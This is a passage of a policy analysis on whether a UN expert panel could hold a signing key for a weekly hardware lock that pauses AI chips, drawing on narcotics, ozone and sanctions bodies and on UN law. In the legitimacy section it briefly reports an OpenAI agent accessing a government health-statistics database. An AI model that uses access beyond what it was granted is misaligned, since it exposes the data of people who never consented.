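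A safer arrangement would divide the work roughly as the IPCC and the Conference of the Parties do, with scientists assessing the danger and someone else holding the key. The key holder could then rely on the scientists' reputation without putting all of it at risk. But the key holder would have to be free to disagree with them. If it had to refuse to sign whenever they reported a danger, the scientists would in effect be making the decision, and governments would again have good reason to pressure them.

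## Have other UN expert bodies held operational powers?

At least one UN expert body does more than advise. The International Narcotics Control Board, a group of 13 experts, helps set a yearly limit on how much morphine and other narcotic drugs each country may make and import. It is the closest precedent for giving experts a signing key. But the Board limits one drug in one country at a time, and it relies on governments to carry out its decisions.

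Two other expert bodies that might look like precedents have had less power. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel evaluates requests to keep using chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but governments decide whether to grant them. A panel of experts on North Korea could only investigate and report on how countries applied UN sanctions, and Russia ended the panel's work with a veto in 2024.

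### How an estimate becomes a limit

The Board gets its powers from the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), which governments amended in 1972. It replaced two older bodies, and its predecessors go back to the League of Nations. Governments therefore had decades of experience with this kind of control before they created the Board, and it did not develop from an advisory panel.

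Each year a government sends the Board an estimate of how much of each drug the country needs. Suppose it expects patients to use 100 kilograms of morphine and factories to turn another 20 into other medicines. It has 40 kilograms in stock and wants 50 by the end of December, so it needs 10 more:

100 + 20 + 10 = 130 kilograms

The Board can ask for more information before it confirms the estimate, and it may change the figure if the government agrees. If they can't agree, the Board may set and publish its own estimate, though the Convention doesn't specify what happens if the government rejects that estimate. If a government sends no estimate, the Board sets one as far as possible.

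Under the Convention, the estimates "shall not be exceeded". If the country exports no morphine, it may make and import a total of 130 kilograms that year. If it makes and imports 145, the Board deducts any excess that remains at the end of the year from the next year's total. If all 15 extra kilograms remain and the new estimate is again 130, the country may make and import only 115.

The Board can also act during the year if trade figures show that other countries have sent a country more of a drug than its estimate allows. The Board may notify the exporting countries, which must then stop authorizing exports of that drug to that country for the rest of the year. They may resume if the importing government sends a supplementary estimate that covers both the excess and what it still needs. They may also send a shipment they consider essential for treating the sick.

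This notice is the nearest thing in the Convention to withholding a signature, because a finding by experts obliges governments to stop a trade. But the Board learns of problems slowly, because governments report their imports and exports quarterly and have a month after each quarter to do so. A shipment on 2 January may not appear in the Board's figures until the end of April, by which time about 17 of Buterin's weekly signatures would have fallen due.

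According to INCB's *Report of the International Narcotics Control Board for 2024* (2025), the Board reviewed and approved more than 3,800 estimates that year and established 380, for over 1,500 tons of drugs. That is more than 70 approvals a week, but the Board held only three regular sessions, so its staff presumably did most of the work. A key holder's staff could handle routine signing in much the same way, but they would need clear instructions about when to stop and call the members.

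The Board has much less power over drugs that governments keep for "special purposes". It cannot demand explanations of governments' needs for these drugs or question the statistics on them. The Convention defines special purposes only as special government purposes and exceptional circumstances, which seems broad enough to cover an army's medical stores. So the Board, the best precedent for expert control, has the least power over armies, where Buterin thinks control matters most.

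### Who sits on the Board

The UN's Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 governments, elects the members for five years. It chooses three people with medical or pharmaceutical experience from a list of at least five that the World Health Organization (WHO) supplies, and the other ten from names that governments put forward. Governments can therefore choose between candidates, which they could not do with the single list for the AI Panel.

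Several of the Board's rules would repair faults in the Panel's design:

| Problem | The Board's rule |
|---|---|
| Pressure from employers | Members receive pay and may not hold a post that could impair their impartiality |
| Members who stop taking part | Missing three consecutive sessions counts as resigning |
| Misconduct or conflicts of interest | Nine members can recommend that the Council dismiss a colleague |
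| Empty seats | The Council elects a replacement as soon as possible |
| A gap between terms | A member serves until the eve of the first meeting that the successor may attend |

The last rule would be especially useful to a key holder. Allowing members to stand for re-election is a weaker feature, because it gives them a reason to please the governments that vote.

The Board has been much less open than the Panel. *Unique in International Relations* (Barrett, 2008) reports criticism of it as one of the most secretive bodies in the UN system, with closed meetings and no published minutes. It has since opened up a little, and it consulted civil society groups at its May 2024 session. Some secrecy is reasonable when a government is explaining a possible breach, but a key holder that stopped most of the world's AI hardware would have to explain why in public almost immediately.

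### How often has the Board used its strongest measures?

Article 14 of the Convention allows the Board to put growing pressure on a country that seriously endangers the treaty's aims. The Board begins by asking the government for an explanation or proposing confidential talks. It may then call for remedies and propose a study in the country, but the government can decline the study. If these steps fail, the Board can report the matter to the other parties and the Council. As a last resort, it may recommend that other countries stop sending drugs to the country, buying drugs from it, or both.

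Even this last measure is only a recommendation, so the Board's most drastic step binds governments less than its routine notice about an exceeded estimate. Governments were evidently more willing to accept an automatic consequence when experts compared two numbers than when they judged a country's conduct. This suggests that governments may also be reluctant to be bound by a key holder's judgment about whether people are losing control of AI.

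The Board seems never to have recommended stopping a country's trade. In May 2000 it invoked article 14 against Afghanistan, drawing international attention to the problem and calling for cooperation at the highest levels, according to UNAMA, the UN mission there. More than five years later, the Board's President said the article would "remain invoked" until Afghanistan made significant progress (UN Information Service Vienna, 2005). The Board later turned to article 14 bis, a gentler provision. It allows the Board to recommend technical or financial help, and Afghanistan agreed to its use, according to the UN Information Service Vienna.

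The Board had reason to be cautious with Afghanistan, because a trade stop would have done little against opium that people were already growing and selling illegally, and it might have deprived patients of medicine. The Board has also been cautious towards richer countries. A growing number of states have allowed recreational cannabis markets, contrary to the drug treaties. IDPC and GDPO (2023), two groups that study drug policy, note that the Board's President had drawn attention to its powers under article 14, although the Board's annual report didn't mention them in connection with cannabis.

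The voting rule also makes strong action harder. Decisions under article 14 need two-thirds of the whole Board, or nine votes, so five members can block them. If a 13-member key holder adopted this rule for refusing to sign, five members could keep the chips running through an emergency.

### What limits the Board?

The Board depends heavily on information from governments and can't always visit countries to check it. It reported that it made no country missions in 2024 because the UN was short of cash. The Convention requires the UN to pay the Board's expenses, so even a body created by treaty is exposed to the UN's cash shortages.

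Limits also prevent oversupply of a drug better than they prevent shortages. INCB (2026) reports that people in North America and Europe consume most of the world's morphine and similar painkillers, although there is enough raw material for everyone. One likely reason is that some governments' estimates are too low. The Board can query those estimates, but it can't build the clinics or train the doctors that would raise demand.

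The politics around the Board have become harsher too. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs, where governments make drug policy, had always adopted its resolutions by consensus. In 2024 it voted on two, and in 2025 its members requested votes on every draft. The Board regrets the loss of the "Vienna spirit" of compromise. Its work seems to have continued, which suggests that a treaty can protect an expert body even when governments in the Commission are divided.

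### The ozone experts advise and governments decide

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 requires countries to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. These include methyl bromide, a fumigant for soil and stored goods that the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Methyl Bromide and the Montreal Protocol* calls extremely effective. Developed countries had to end most uses by January 2005, but they could ask for yearly exemptions for "critical" uses. Governments nominate a use, a committee of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel evaluates it, and the parties to the Protocol decide whether to exempt it.

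The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2022 critical-use nominations for methyl bromide* (2022) lists 20 experts from 12 countries as members of the ozone panel. The parties have adopted conflict-of-interest guidelines for these experts. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat publishes their declarations in its *Disclosure of Interest Declaration* (2026), whereas the AI Panel had published no individual declarations when its first report came out. Ian Porter, who co-chairs the methyl bromide committee, declares that he is a research professor in Australia and has led research into alternatives to the chemical.

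Canada's last request shows how the process works. Canada asked for methyl bromide for use in 2025 on strawberry runners, the young plants that nurseries supply to fruit growers. The experts issued an interim report in May 2024 (the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues*, 2024) and another in August. The parties met at the end of October and allowed Canada to make or import 2.85 tonnes, minus any available stocks.

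The parties' text, the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, gives the amount granted but not the amount Canada requested or the amount the experts recommended. It praises the experts' reports as "science-based, independent and robust" and says that all parties "should strive to respect" the results. This is warm language for a UN text, but it leaves governments free to depart from the advice. The parties noted the experts' finding that alternatives gave excellent results when used in combination, but still granted the exemption. In return, Canada committed not to request another for 2026.

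Such exemptions used to be far larger. In August 2005 the EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2005) authorized 610,665 kilograms for supplemental critical uses in the United States, more than 200 times Canada's exemption for 2025. The rule also shows that an international permission still had to pass into national law before anyone could use it. By June 2025, Canada's regulator had cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, according to Farms.com's *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

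In one respect this arrangement is more like Buterin's lock than the narcotics system is, because a critical-use exemption expires and the ban applies unless the parties agree on a new one. Governments have accepted that default, but for a chemical with substitutes, where a refusal would have hurt some strawberry nurseries. They also had about five months between the interim report and their meeting, and Buterin's lock would have required more than twenty weekly signatures in that time.

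### One veto ended the North Korea panel

The Security Council set up its panel of experts on North Korea in 2009. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the Secretary-General appointed the eight members, who analysed information for the Council committee that oversees the sanctions. The experts could describe a suspicious shipment to this committee of governments but had no power to stop it.

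Their mandate rested on a paragraph in the 2009 resolution and another from 2013, as TASS's *Russia vetoes extension of mandate of UN experts on sanctions against DPRK* reports, and the Council had to keep extending it. The Council was due to vote on the next extension on 22 March 2024. Members postponed the vote to allow more negotiation, but that apparently produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024).

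On 28 March, 13 of the Council's 15 members voted for the extension and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it. Russia had repeatedly agreed to the monitoring before (Lederer, 2024). The extension would have lasted until 30 April 2025, the United Nations reports. Without it, the panel's work ended about a month after the vote.

Russia vetoed the panel only weeks after the experts had said they were looking into reports of arms transfers between Russia and North Korea, according to *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024). Russia complained that the panel focused on "trivial matters". Five governments, including the United States and South Korea, accused Russia of trying to silence independent investigations, in a joint statement published by the Permanent Mission of Japan to the United Nations (2024). Those governments are hardly neutral, but the timing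 makes their explanation more plausible than Russia's. Whatever its motive, Russia was able to end the panel's monitoring while the panel was investigating it.

The sanctions stayed in force, so the veto removed only the people monitoring them. The problem would be worse if a key holder's mandate needed periodic renewal, because a state with a veto could shut down the world's industrial AI by blocking the renewal. Designers could avoid this by letting the chips run freely whenever no valid mandate exists, but then a state with a veto could end any pause by vetoing the next renewal.

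A twenty-year mandate would make such a block rarer but not impossible. The narcotics board avoids the problem because its existence doesn't depend on a regular vote. States can leave the Convention, but no single state can abolish the Board for the others. Its authority, like that of nuclear safeguards inspections, comes from commitments that states made in advance.

### How far do these cases carry over to a weekly signature?

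The narcotics board shows that governments will let independent experts help set limits on valuable goods, and will keep doing so for decades. But national officials license the morphine, apply the ozone exemptions and enforce the sanctions, so they can delay or disobey if they think the experts are badly wrong. Buterin's chips would stop as soon as a signature was missing, so a key holder would have more direct power over hardware than the Board has ever had over drugs.

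These bodies also handle problems in small pieces. If the Board made a bad mistake in one per cent of its 3,800 approvals, supplementary estimates could correct most of the 38 mistakes while other countries carried on as usual. A key holder's mistaken refusal would affect every country at once. A system of national compute limits would be more like the Board's work, but Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures rule it out.

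Speed is a less serious obstacle than the Board's slow statistics suggest. UN News (2026) reports that more than 190 countries and territories used an online system in 2025 to monitor over 34,000 planned shipments of chemicals that can be used to make drugs. That is about 650 a week, and the notices go out before the goods leave. International bodies can evidently run a fast routine when governments agree on what to send and what to check. But this system passes information between governments, which is easier than deciding whether a new AI incident justifies a halt.

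The Convention divides up that kind of judgment. WHO experts assess whether a drug is dangerous, governments in the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decide whether to control it, and the Board then works out the quantities. A key holder's job could be similarly narrow if another body decided when a pause should begin, but that body would then hold most of the power.

The drug treaty also lets the Commission order provisional controls when new evidence arrives, before it makes a final decision. A government may ask the Economic and Social Council to review the Commission's decision to control a drug, but the decision stays in force during the review. A refusal to sign would also have to stay in force during an appeal, because otherwise any government could interrupt a compute pause by filing one.

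## By what legal steps could either body be given a key?

The General Assembly could probably authorize the Panel to hold a signing key for AI chips, perhaps as early as December 2027, but it couldn't make anybody build chips that require the Panel's signature. That would take an order from the Security Council, a treaty, or action by the governments or companies that control the supply of chips. The same is true of the Dialogue, except that the Assembly would first have to turn it from a yearly meeting into a body with members.

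### Changing the mandate at the 2027 review

The Assembly could reconsider both bodies' terms of reference at the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, which it has already scheduled. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* places the review in the eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, and bases it on a progress report by the Secretary-General. According to IISD's *UNGA adopts outcome of high level meeting on WSIS 20*, member states have since called it the 2027 high-level meeting, so they seem to expect it before the end of that year.

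The review is a convenient moment rather than a legal requirement, because the Assembly wrote the terms of reference and can rewrite them at any session. What it can put in them depends on the UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty:

| Charter article | What the Assembly may do |
|---|---|
| 10 | Discuss anything within the Charter's scope and make recommendations |
| 11 | Do the same for peace and security, but refer a question to the Security Council if "action" is necessary |
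| 12 | Make no recommendation on a dispute that the Council is handling, unless the Council asks |
| 13 | Start studies and make recommendations to promote cooperation |
| 14 | Recommend measures for settling harmful situations peacefully |
| 22 | Create the subsidiary organs it needs for its own functions |

Most of these are powers to recommend. Governments promised in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, but not the Assembly's recommendations. Companies aren't parties to the Charter, so even a binding UN decision normally applies to them only through national law.

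Under article 18, most Assembly decisions need a simple majority of the members voting, but "important questions", which include recommendations on peace and security, need two-thirds. A decision to grant a signing key would probably count as important. If all 193 members voted, it would need 129 votes in favour, and 65 votes against could block it. Abstentions don't count, so the threshold is often much lower. Under the two-thirds rule, the vote of 117 to 2 that appointed the Panel would have needed only 80 in favour.

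No country has a veto in the Assembly, but delegations prefer consensus, which gives small groups more influence than their votes would. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted UN member states* reports that more than ten states broke the silence procedure on the Compact in 2024. Russia and five co-sponsors then proposed a last-minute amendment to the Pact for the Future, saying that the UN must not intervene in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly adopted the Pact anyway. Article 2(7) of the Charter already contains a similar rule, and governments opposed to a UN signer would surely quote it, since a data centre on their own soil looks like a domestic matter.

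If the vote succeeded, the Panel would have legal authority to publish a weekly message. It would need money to do so, because the UN General Assembly currently asks the Secretary-General to support both bodies "within existing resources". The message would have no effect until somebody sold chips that check for it.

### Three court opinions on the Assembly's powers

The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has considered the limits of such powers in three advisory opinions. These opinions don't bind governments, but they are the best available guide to whether the Assembly could also make the Panel's refusals binding.

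The first case followed the killing of UN mediator Folke Bernadotte in Jerusalem in 1948. The Assembly asked whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for harm to one of its agents, a power the Charter doesn't mention. The International Court of Justice's *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949) answered yes. The judges held that, besides the powers stated in the Charter, the UN has those that follow "by necessary implication as being essential to the performance of its duties".

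That test offers only limited support for giving either body a key. The Panel's duty is to assess research, which it did in 2026 without stopping any chips. Supporters would have to show that pausing compute is one of the UN's own duties, perhaps as part of keeping the peace, and that the UN couldn't perform that duty without a key.

The 1949 opinion would be more useful to the members once they had the job. The judges defined an agent as anyone, paid or unpaid, through whom the UN acts, and reasoned that agents shouldn't have to rely on their own governments for protection. If a government breached its obligations to the UN by harming a member for refusing to sign, the UN could claim compensation, but it could take the claim to a tribunal only if that government agreed.

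The case closest to a signing key concerned the UN's own staff. In 1949 the Assembly set up an Administrative Tribunal to hear their disputes with the organisation. Four years later the Secretary-General asked for $179,420 to pay the tribunal's awards in eleven cases, and some governments thought the Assembly could refuse. The International Court of Justice decided by nine votes to three that it could not, in *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954). Although the Assembly has no judicial functions, it had created a tribunal whose judgments it had to follow.

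The judges reasoned that in setting up the tribunal, the Assembly was using its power under Article 101 of the Charter to regulate the UN's staff, not handing over a function of its own. So the Assembly can give a body powers that the Assembly doesn't exercise itself, as long as the Charter gives the Assembly authority over the subject. It has authority over UN employees but none over private data centres in Virginia or Guizhou. On this reasoning, it could perhaps put the UN's own computers under the control of a signing key held by the Panel.

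The tribunal also shows how much independence the Assembly can grant. Under the tribunal's statute, the Assembly could dismiss a member only if all the other members found that person unsuited. But the judges pointed out that the Assembly could still abolish the tribunal or change its rules for future cases. If a key holder were created by a resolution alone, a majority could likewise abolish it or change its rules during a pause, and replace the people due to decide on the next signature.

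The third opinion dealt with the cost of peacekeeping in the Middle East and the Congo. Some governments argued that only the Security Council could take action for peace, and that they therefore didn't have to share the costs. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the International Court of Justice rejected this by nine votes to five. Only the Council may order coercion, but the Assembly had not coerced anyone when it sent a force to Egypt in 1956, because Egypt had consented. The Court explained that the Assembly's subsidiary organs may investigate, observe and supervise, but that how the UN uses them "depends on the consent of the State or States concerned".

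A weekly signature that states had agreed to would look like supervision by consent, which the Assembly could probably arrange. Stopping an unwilling state's chips would look like coercion. A state that agreed and later changed its mind is harder to classify. When Egypt withdrew its consent in May 1967, the UN peacekeeping force left, but locked chips would still need a signature to run after their government withdrew its consent. The form of the original consent would therefore matter a great deal, and a vote for an Assembly resolution is a rather weak form.

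Two of the judges raised points that opponents of a UN signer could use. The Soviet judge Vladimir Koretsky, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koretsky*, complained that his colleagues had played down the force's military purpose by denying that it was there to enforce anything. Critics could likewise say that a "missing signature" is a polite name for a forced shutdown. The British judge, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, saw no rigid division of peacekeeping between the Council and the Assembly, but argued that where the Charter does give one organ an exclusive function, its drafters must have cared about that organ's composition. Five members of the Council have vetoes, including the United States and China, so an Assembly body that could stop American or Chinese chips by force would take away a protection both countries have had since 1945.

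Supporters could reply that no one could strike the mandate down. The judges presume that an act suited to one of the UN's purposes is within its powers, each organ initially decides its own jurisdiction, and the UN has no procedure for annulling a decision. The Assembly could ask for another advisory opinion, but the three described here took 18 to 31 weeks from request to answer, and a signature would be due every week. Even if the mandate were valid, it would not oblige anyone to obey.

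Some Assembly decisions, including those on the budget, do bind members. The Assembly could therefore make every member help pay for the key holder's vault and staff, even though some governments would be free to ignore the key holder's refusals.

### An order from the Security Council

Under Chapter VII of the Charter, the Security Council can decide that something threatens the peace and then order measures that every UN member must carry out. This takes nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. The Council used these powers in 1993 to create a criminal court for the former Yugoslavia, although the Council can't try anyone itself, and in 2001 to order all states to make financing terrorism a crime.

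The Council could therefore tell every state to ban the sale of industrial AI hardware that lacks the lock, and to apply the ban to its own armed forces. It could name the Panel as a signer if the Assembly agreed. It would be simpler to give the job to the Secretary-General, whom article 98 obliges to perform the functions the Council entrusts to him. But he would be a less independent signer than the Panel, because he cannot be appointed without the Council's recommendation.

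Any of the five permanent members could veto the order. If the Council adopted it without an end date, it would last until the Council voted to end it, and any permanent member could veto that vote too. France alone, for example, could keep the signing system running against the wishes of the other fourteen members. The North Korea panel ended because its mandate, unlike an open-ended order, needed regular renewal.

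This is legally the strongest power, but the system would need the continuing cooperation of the United States and China, because either could ignore the order and veto any attempt to punish it for doing so.

### A treaty

States could also create the function by treaty, as they did for the International Narcotics Control Board. Governments that ratified the treaty would have to require the lock and accept a refusal to sign, and they would then pass laws binding their companies.

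A treaty could name the Panel as the signer, but the Assembly would have to accept the new task. The treaty's parties might also dislike this choice, because the whole Assembly, including countries that had refused to join the treaty, appoints the Panel's members. A new body would be simpler, because the parties could set its voting rules, budget and liability themselves. The Panel could then advise the new body.

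No state can veto a treaty among others, but the negotiators have to decide whose ratification it needs before it takes effect. If they require ratification by the United States and China, either can keep it from taking effect. The nuclear test ban treaty of 1996 requires 44 named states to ratify and is still not in force. If the negotiators don't require both countries, the treaty may take effect without covering most of the world's AI compute. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting would have to approve it, so 34 could block it.

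The lock would make such a treaty unusually hard to leave. A country that withdrew would still need the treaty body's signature to run its locked chips, unless it broke the lock or bought new hardware, whereas a country that leaves an ordinary arms treaty can start building weapons at once. This would strengthen the treaty but also give cautious governments a good reason not to sign.

### National laws and chipmakers' contracts

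A few companies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips, so a few governments could regulate most new hardware without waiting for the rest. If the US Congress required American companies to fit every industrial AI chip they sell with a lock that checks for the Panel's signature, the law would affect NVIDIA's customers abroad as well as at home, and no foreign parliament would have a vote on it. The Assembly would still have to authorize the Panel to sign, because otherwise nobody would have permission to make the signature the chips require.

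The President could veto the law, the courts might strike it down, and a later Congress could repeal it. The Panel would decide each week whether the chips ran, but only while the US government allowed it to. Chips that Chinese companies design for the Chinese market would probably stay outside the scheme unless China passed a similar law.

Contracts would be even weaker. A chipmaker could promise its customers and the UN that its products would require the signature, but customers who disliked this could buy from a rival. Several chipmakers would therefore have to act together, which might break competition law.

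### Who would sign the contract?

The Panel probably couldn't sign a contract with NVIDIA, because it doesn't seem to have legal personality, which is the capacity to make contracts, own property and sue in its own name. Resolution 79/325 created it within the United Nations and gave it no separate status. The UN itself has legal personality in its members' national law, under the Charter and the 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations.

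The Secretary-General, or an official he authorized, would therefore sign for the UN. In 1954, the International Court of Justice described him playing a similar role in staff contracts. The UN would also own the vault and the signing equipment. A future Secretary-General might claim control of the key unless both the contract and the mandate left the weekly decision to the members alone.

### Who would pay for a wrongful halt?

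The 1946 Convention protects the UN from every form of legal process unless the UN waives its immunity. Panel members, as experts on mission, have immunity for their official acts, though the Secretary-General can waive it. These protections would help a key holder stay independent, because no national judge could order it to sign and no police force could lawfully seize the key from UN premises.

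Anyone harmed by a mistake would be much worse off, because they could not expect to win a case against the UN in a national court. If a technician's error stopped the chips for a week, for example, a cloud company might lose $70 million and a hospital might lose the system that reads its scans.

The Convention does require the UN to provide some way of settling private disputes, but the UN has had a large say in which claims qualify. Peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed about 10,000 people. The UN declared the victims' claims "not receivable", and in 2016 a US appeals court upheld its immunity. Businesses that lost money in a halt might sue the chipmaker instead, so a sensible chipmaker would ask a government to cover such losses before agreeing to fit the lock.

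In the 1954 opinion, the judges thought the UN could hardly deny its own staff a remedy when it was immune in national courts. The same argument supports a fairer arrangement for wrongful halts, in which a tribunal would hear claims for losses. If 100 companies each lost $70 million, the bill would be $7 billion, about twice the UN's regular annual budget. The Assembly would have to pay it if it had made the tribunal's awards final.

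From 1953 the staff tribunal's awards were normally capped at two years' salary, and a tribunal for halts would need a cap too. That tribunal should probably award compensation for technical errors but not for honest decisions to refuse, since members who feared a huge claim would be too ready to sign.

### Could a non-military body stop military chips?

The resolution's non-military limit makes the Panel a more plausible choice for Buterin's non-military signer, though it doesn't guarantee that members have no military ties. But the Panel's signature would let an army's locked chips run along with a hospital's, and its refusal would stop both, so either decision would have military effects outside the Panel's mandate.

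Exempting militaries would remove the legal problem but defeat much of the purpose, since they are Buterin's main worry. In a translation of his essay *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he expects such exemptions to extend to companies that work closely with militaries. Large cloud companies serve both civilian and military customers, so an exemption for their military work would be easy to extend to their civilian work.

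Reaching military hardware is one of Buterin's aims, so it is hard to call the effect on armies incidental. Supporters might still argue that it is incidental, because the Panel would judge civilian evidence and military chips would stop only because they carry the same lock. The 1962 opinion gives this argument some support, since the judges looked at the purpose of the force in Egypt and found no enforcement, although the force consisted of soldiers. Russia, which wanted the limit applied strictly, would object.

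A narrower version is workable under the 3-of-3 rule, because one refusal is enough to stop the chips. The Panel could refuse on civilian evidence only, while another signer watched for military dangers. If that signer did so reliably, the Panel's failure to consider military evidence would do little harm. The Assembly would still have to amend the limit to say that a refusal on civilian grounds may stop military hardware.

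The Assembly could adopt a better amendment to resolution 79/325, one that lets the signer weigh every kind of AI risk but bars serving officers, defence ministry employees and people with military contracts from membership. Treaty negotiators or the Security Council could write the same rules for a new body without amending the resolution.

### How soon could each route work?

The dates below are estimates of the earliest realistic outcome, not forecasts. They are based on the assumptions that serious talks begin in 2027 and that chipmakers need about two years to build a lock into a new product.

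| Route | Legal authority (estimate) | First locked chips on sale (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly changes the mandate | December 2027 | None without one of the other routes |
| Security Council order | Late 2027, and only after a grave incident | Late 2029 |
| Treaty | 2032 | 2032, if chipmakers prepare while governments ratify |
| National law naming a UN signer | 2028 | 2030 |
| Chipmakers' contracts | Early 2028 | 2030 |

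Governments took about seven months in 2025 to agree on the present terms of reference, so talks on a new mandate would have to start by about May 2027 to finish by that December. The treaty date allows two years for negotiation, starting in early 2028, and two more for ratification. Two years for ratification may be optimistic, since the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs took more than three and a half years to enter into force after its adoption.

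National law looks like the quickest way to a working lock in ordinary times, but it depends on the Assembly's vote. If the 2027 review left the mandate unchanged, Congress could still require the lock in 2028, but it would have to name a different signer or wait for a later session of the Assembly.

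## Would a UN key holder be legitimate, and would the states with the chips accept it?

A UN key holder would have a better claim to act for the whole world than any company or single government, but the states with the chips would probably reject it. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI systems and has repeatedly told the UN that it will not accept global control of AI. China wants the UN at the centre of AI rules, but it doesn't seem to have offered to let a UN body stop Chinese chips.

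### The case for a UN signer

People everywhere bear the risks of advanced AI, while a few companies in two countries build nearly all of the leading models. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council on 23 September 2026 that individual countries cannot contain these risks, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The same day, Australia's Prime Minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports. Australia is rich and a close American ally, but its voters had no say in how OpenAI trained or tested that agent.

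Poorer countries have even less influence. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports that the UN's High-level Advisory Body found that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly developing countries, had no part in any of seven prominent AI governance initiatives. Each of these states has a vote in the General Assembly, which could appoint a key holder and set its terms. After the Assembly appointed the Panel, Spain's representative, also speaking for Costa Rica, said that AI requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself", the United Nations reports.

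Even OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, accepts part of this argument. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wanted governments that answer to the public to help make those decisions, which is a weaker position than wanting the UN to make them.

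A UN signer might also be acceptable to rivals who would never accept each other in that role. Beijing would hardly let an American agency decide every week whether Chinese data centres may run, and Washington would feel the same about a Chinese agency. If Buterin's lock is to limit everyone equally, somebody outside both governments has to hold at least one key. This is probably the best argument for the UN, because it doesn't depend on the UN representing the world's people well.

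Supporters can also point out that the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote. Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight* describes members as having "unanimously endorsed" the resolution, which slightly overstates their support, given the reservations of Argentina and the United States. A body that every government let through starts with more goodwill than one founded by a few governments. But the body they let through was advisory, and several of them would surely have demanded a vote on one that could stop their chips.

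### The case against

The main argument against UN control comes from the United States, which objects that other countries would be deciding about American technology. Its representative told the Assembly in February 2026 that the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will determine economic and strategic competition.

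The United States might resent a UN key because it could bear most of the losses from a pause, while states with little computing power would have nearly all the votes in the Assembly. As a rough calculation, assume that a year's pause would cost the owners of the largest AI supercomputers $100 billion, and that losses would be proportional to computing power. On the Panel's figures, the United States would lose about $75 billion and China about $15 billion. The other 191 member states would lose the remaining $10 billion, or about $52 million each on average.

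This calculation leaves out the users. In a pause, a hospital in Nairobi that relied on an American model would lose it on the same day as a hospital in Boston. Most governments would therefore have something to lose if the key holder carelessly refused to sign and, if the danger were real, a great deal to lose if it carelessly signed. The calculation supports giving the countries with the most compute a strong voice, but it is a poor reason to exclude the rest.

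Bargaining between blocs would be harder to prevent. Before the Geneva Dialogue, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions, and Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Poor countries reasonably want training and computers, but if governments controlled the key, a bloc could ask for cheaper chips or more aid in return for the next signature, and it would have 52 chances a year to do so. Independent members with secure terms would be harder to bargain with than ambassadors, though the governments that chose them could still trade votes over their appointment.

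The influence of authoritarian governments worries the United States in particular. A country doesn't have to hold free elections to join the UN or to vote on who runs its bodies. If such governments captured the UN key, the worst they could do with it would be to stop the chips. Under the 3-of-3 rule, they could not keep the chips running if another holder refused to sign. They would also learn nothing from the weekly signature about what any chip was computing, so they could not use it for surveillance. An unjustified halt would still be very serious, especially if a government that was behind in AI had arranged it.

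The key holder would also be only very indirectly accountable to voters. Americans, for example, elect a president, whose ambassador votes every three years on a list of candidates drawn up by the Secretary-General, and those candidates promise to take no instructions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, argued at the Security Council in September 2026 that countries should keep their sovereignty over AI and not pass the responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026).

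A parliament can change the law under which its central bank works, but no single parliament could change the mandate of a UN key holder. This weakens one defense that supporters of a UN signer might offer, which is that central bankers and judges are also distant from voters. A better defense is that nearly everyone outside the United States and China now has no vote on how fast frontier AI develops. A UN key would slightly increase most other people's control while reducing that of Americans.

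The last objection is that the UN cannot enforce a refusal if a state with a lot of chips decides to ignore it. That state could order its manufacturers to leave out the lock, or pay engineers to break it. Its data centres would then run while those of countries that complied stood idle, which might be worse than no pause at all.

### Two seats each and 90 per cent of the compute

Whether this last objection is decisive depends on how many states would have to cooperate. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to The National's account of the Panel's first report. Each country has two of the Panel's 40 members. The table shows how many each would have if seats were allocated on other principles.

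| How to share 40 seats | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Panel as it is | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Equally among UN member states | 0.2 | 0.2 | 39.6 |
| By population (approximate) | 2 | 7 | 31 |
| By power of the top 500 AI supercomputers | 30 | 6 | 4 |

The United States has about the right number of seats for its population, and China has too few. Both have far too few for their computing power, but allocating seats on that basis would give the United States three-quarters of the votes and defeat the purpose of an international signer. No formula is likely to satisfy both the countries that own the computing power and those that fear it.

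The comparison is a little unfair to a body that writes reports, because the Panel's members don't represent their countries. It would be much fairer to a body that held signing keys, because governments would count the nationalities of the people who could switch off their data centres.

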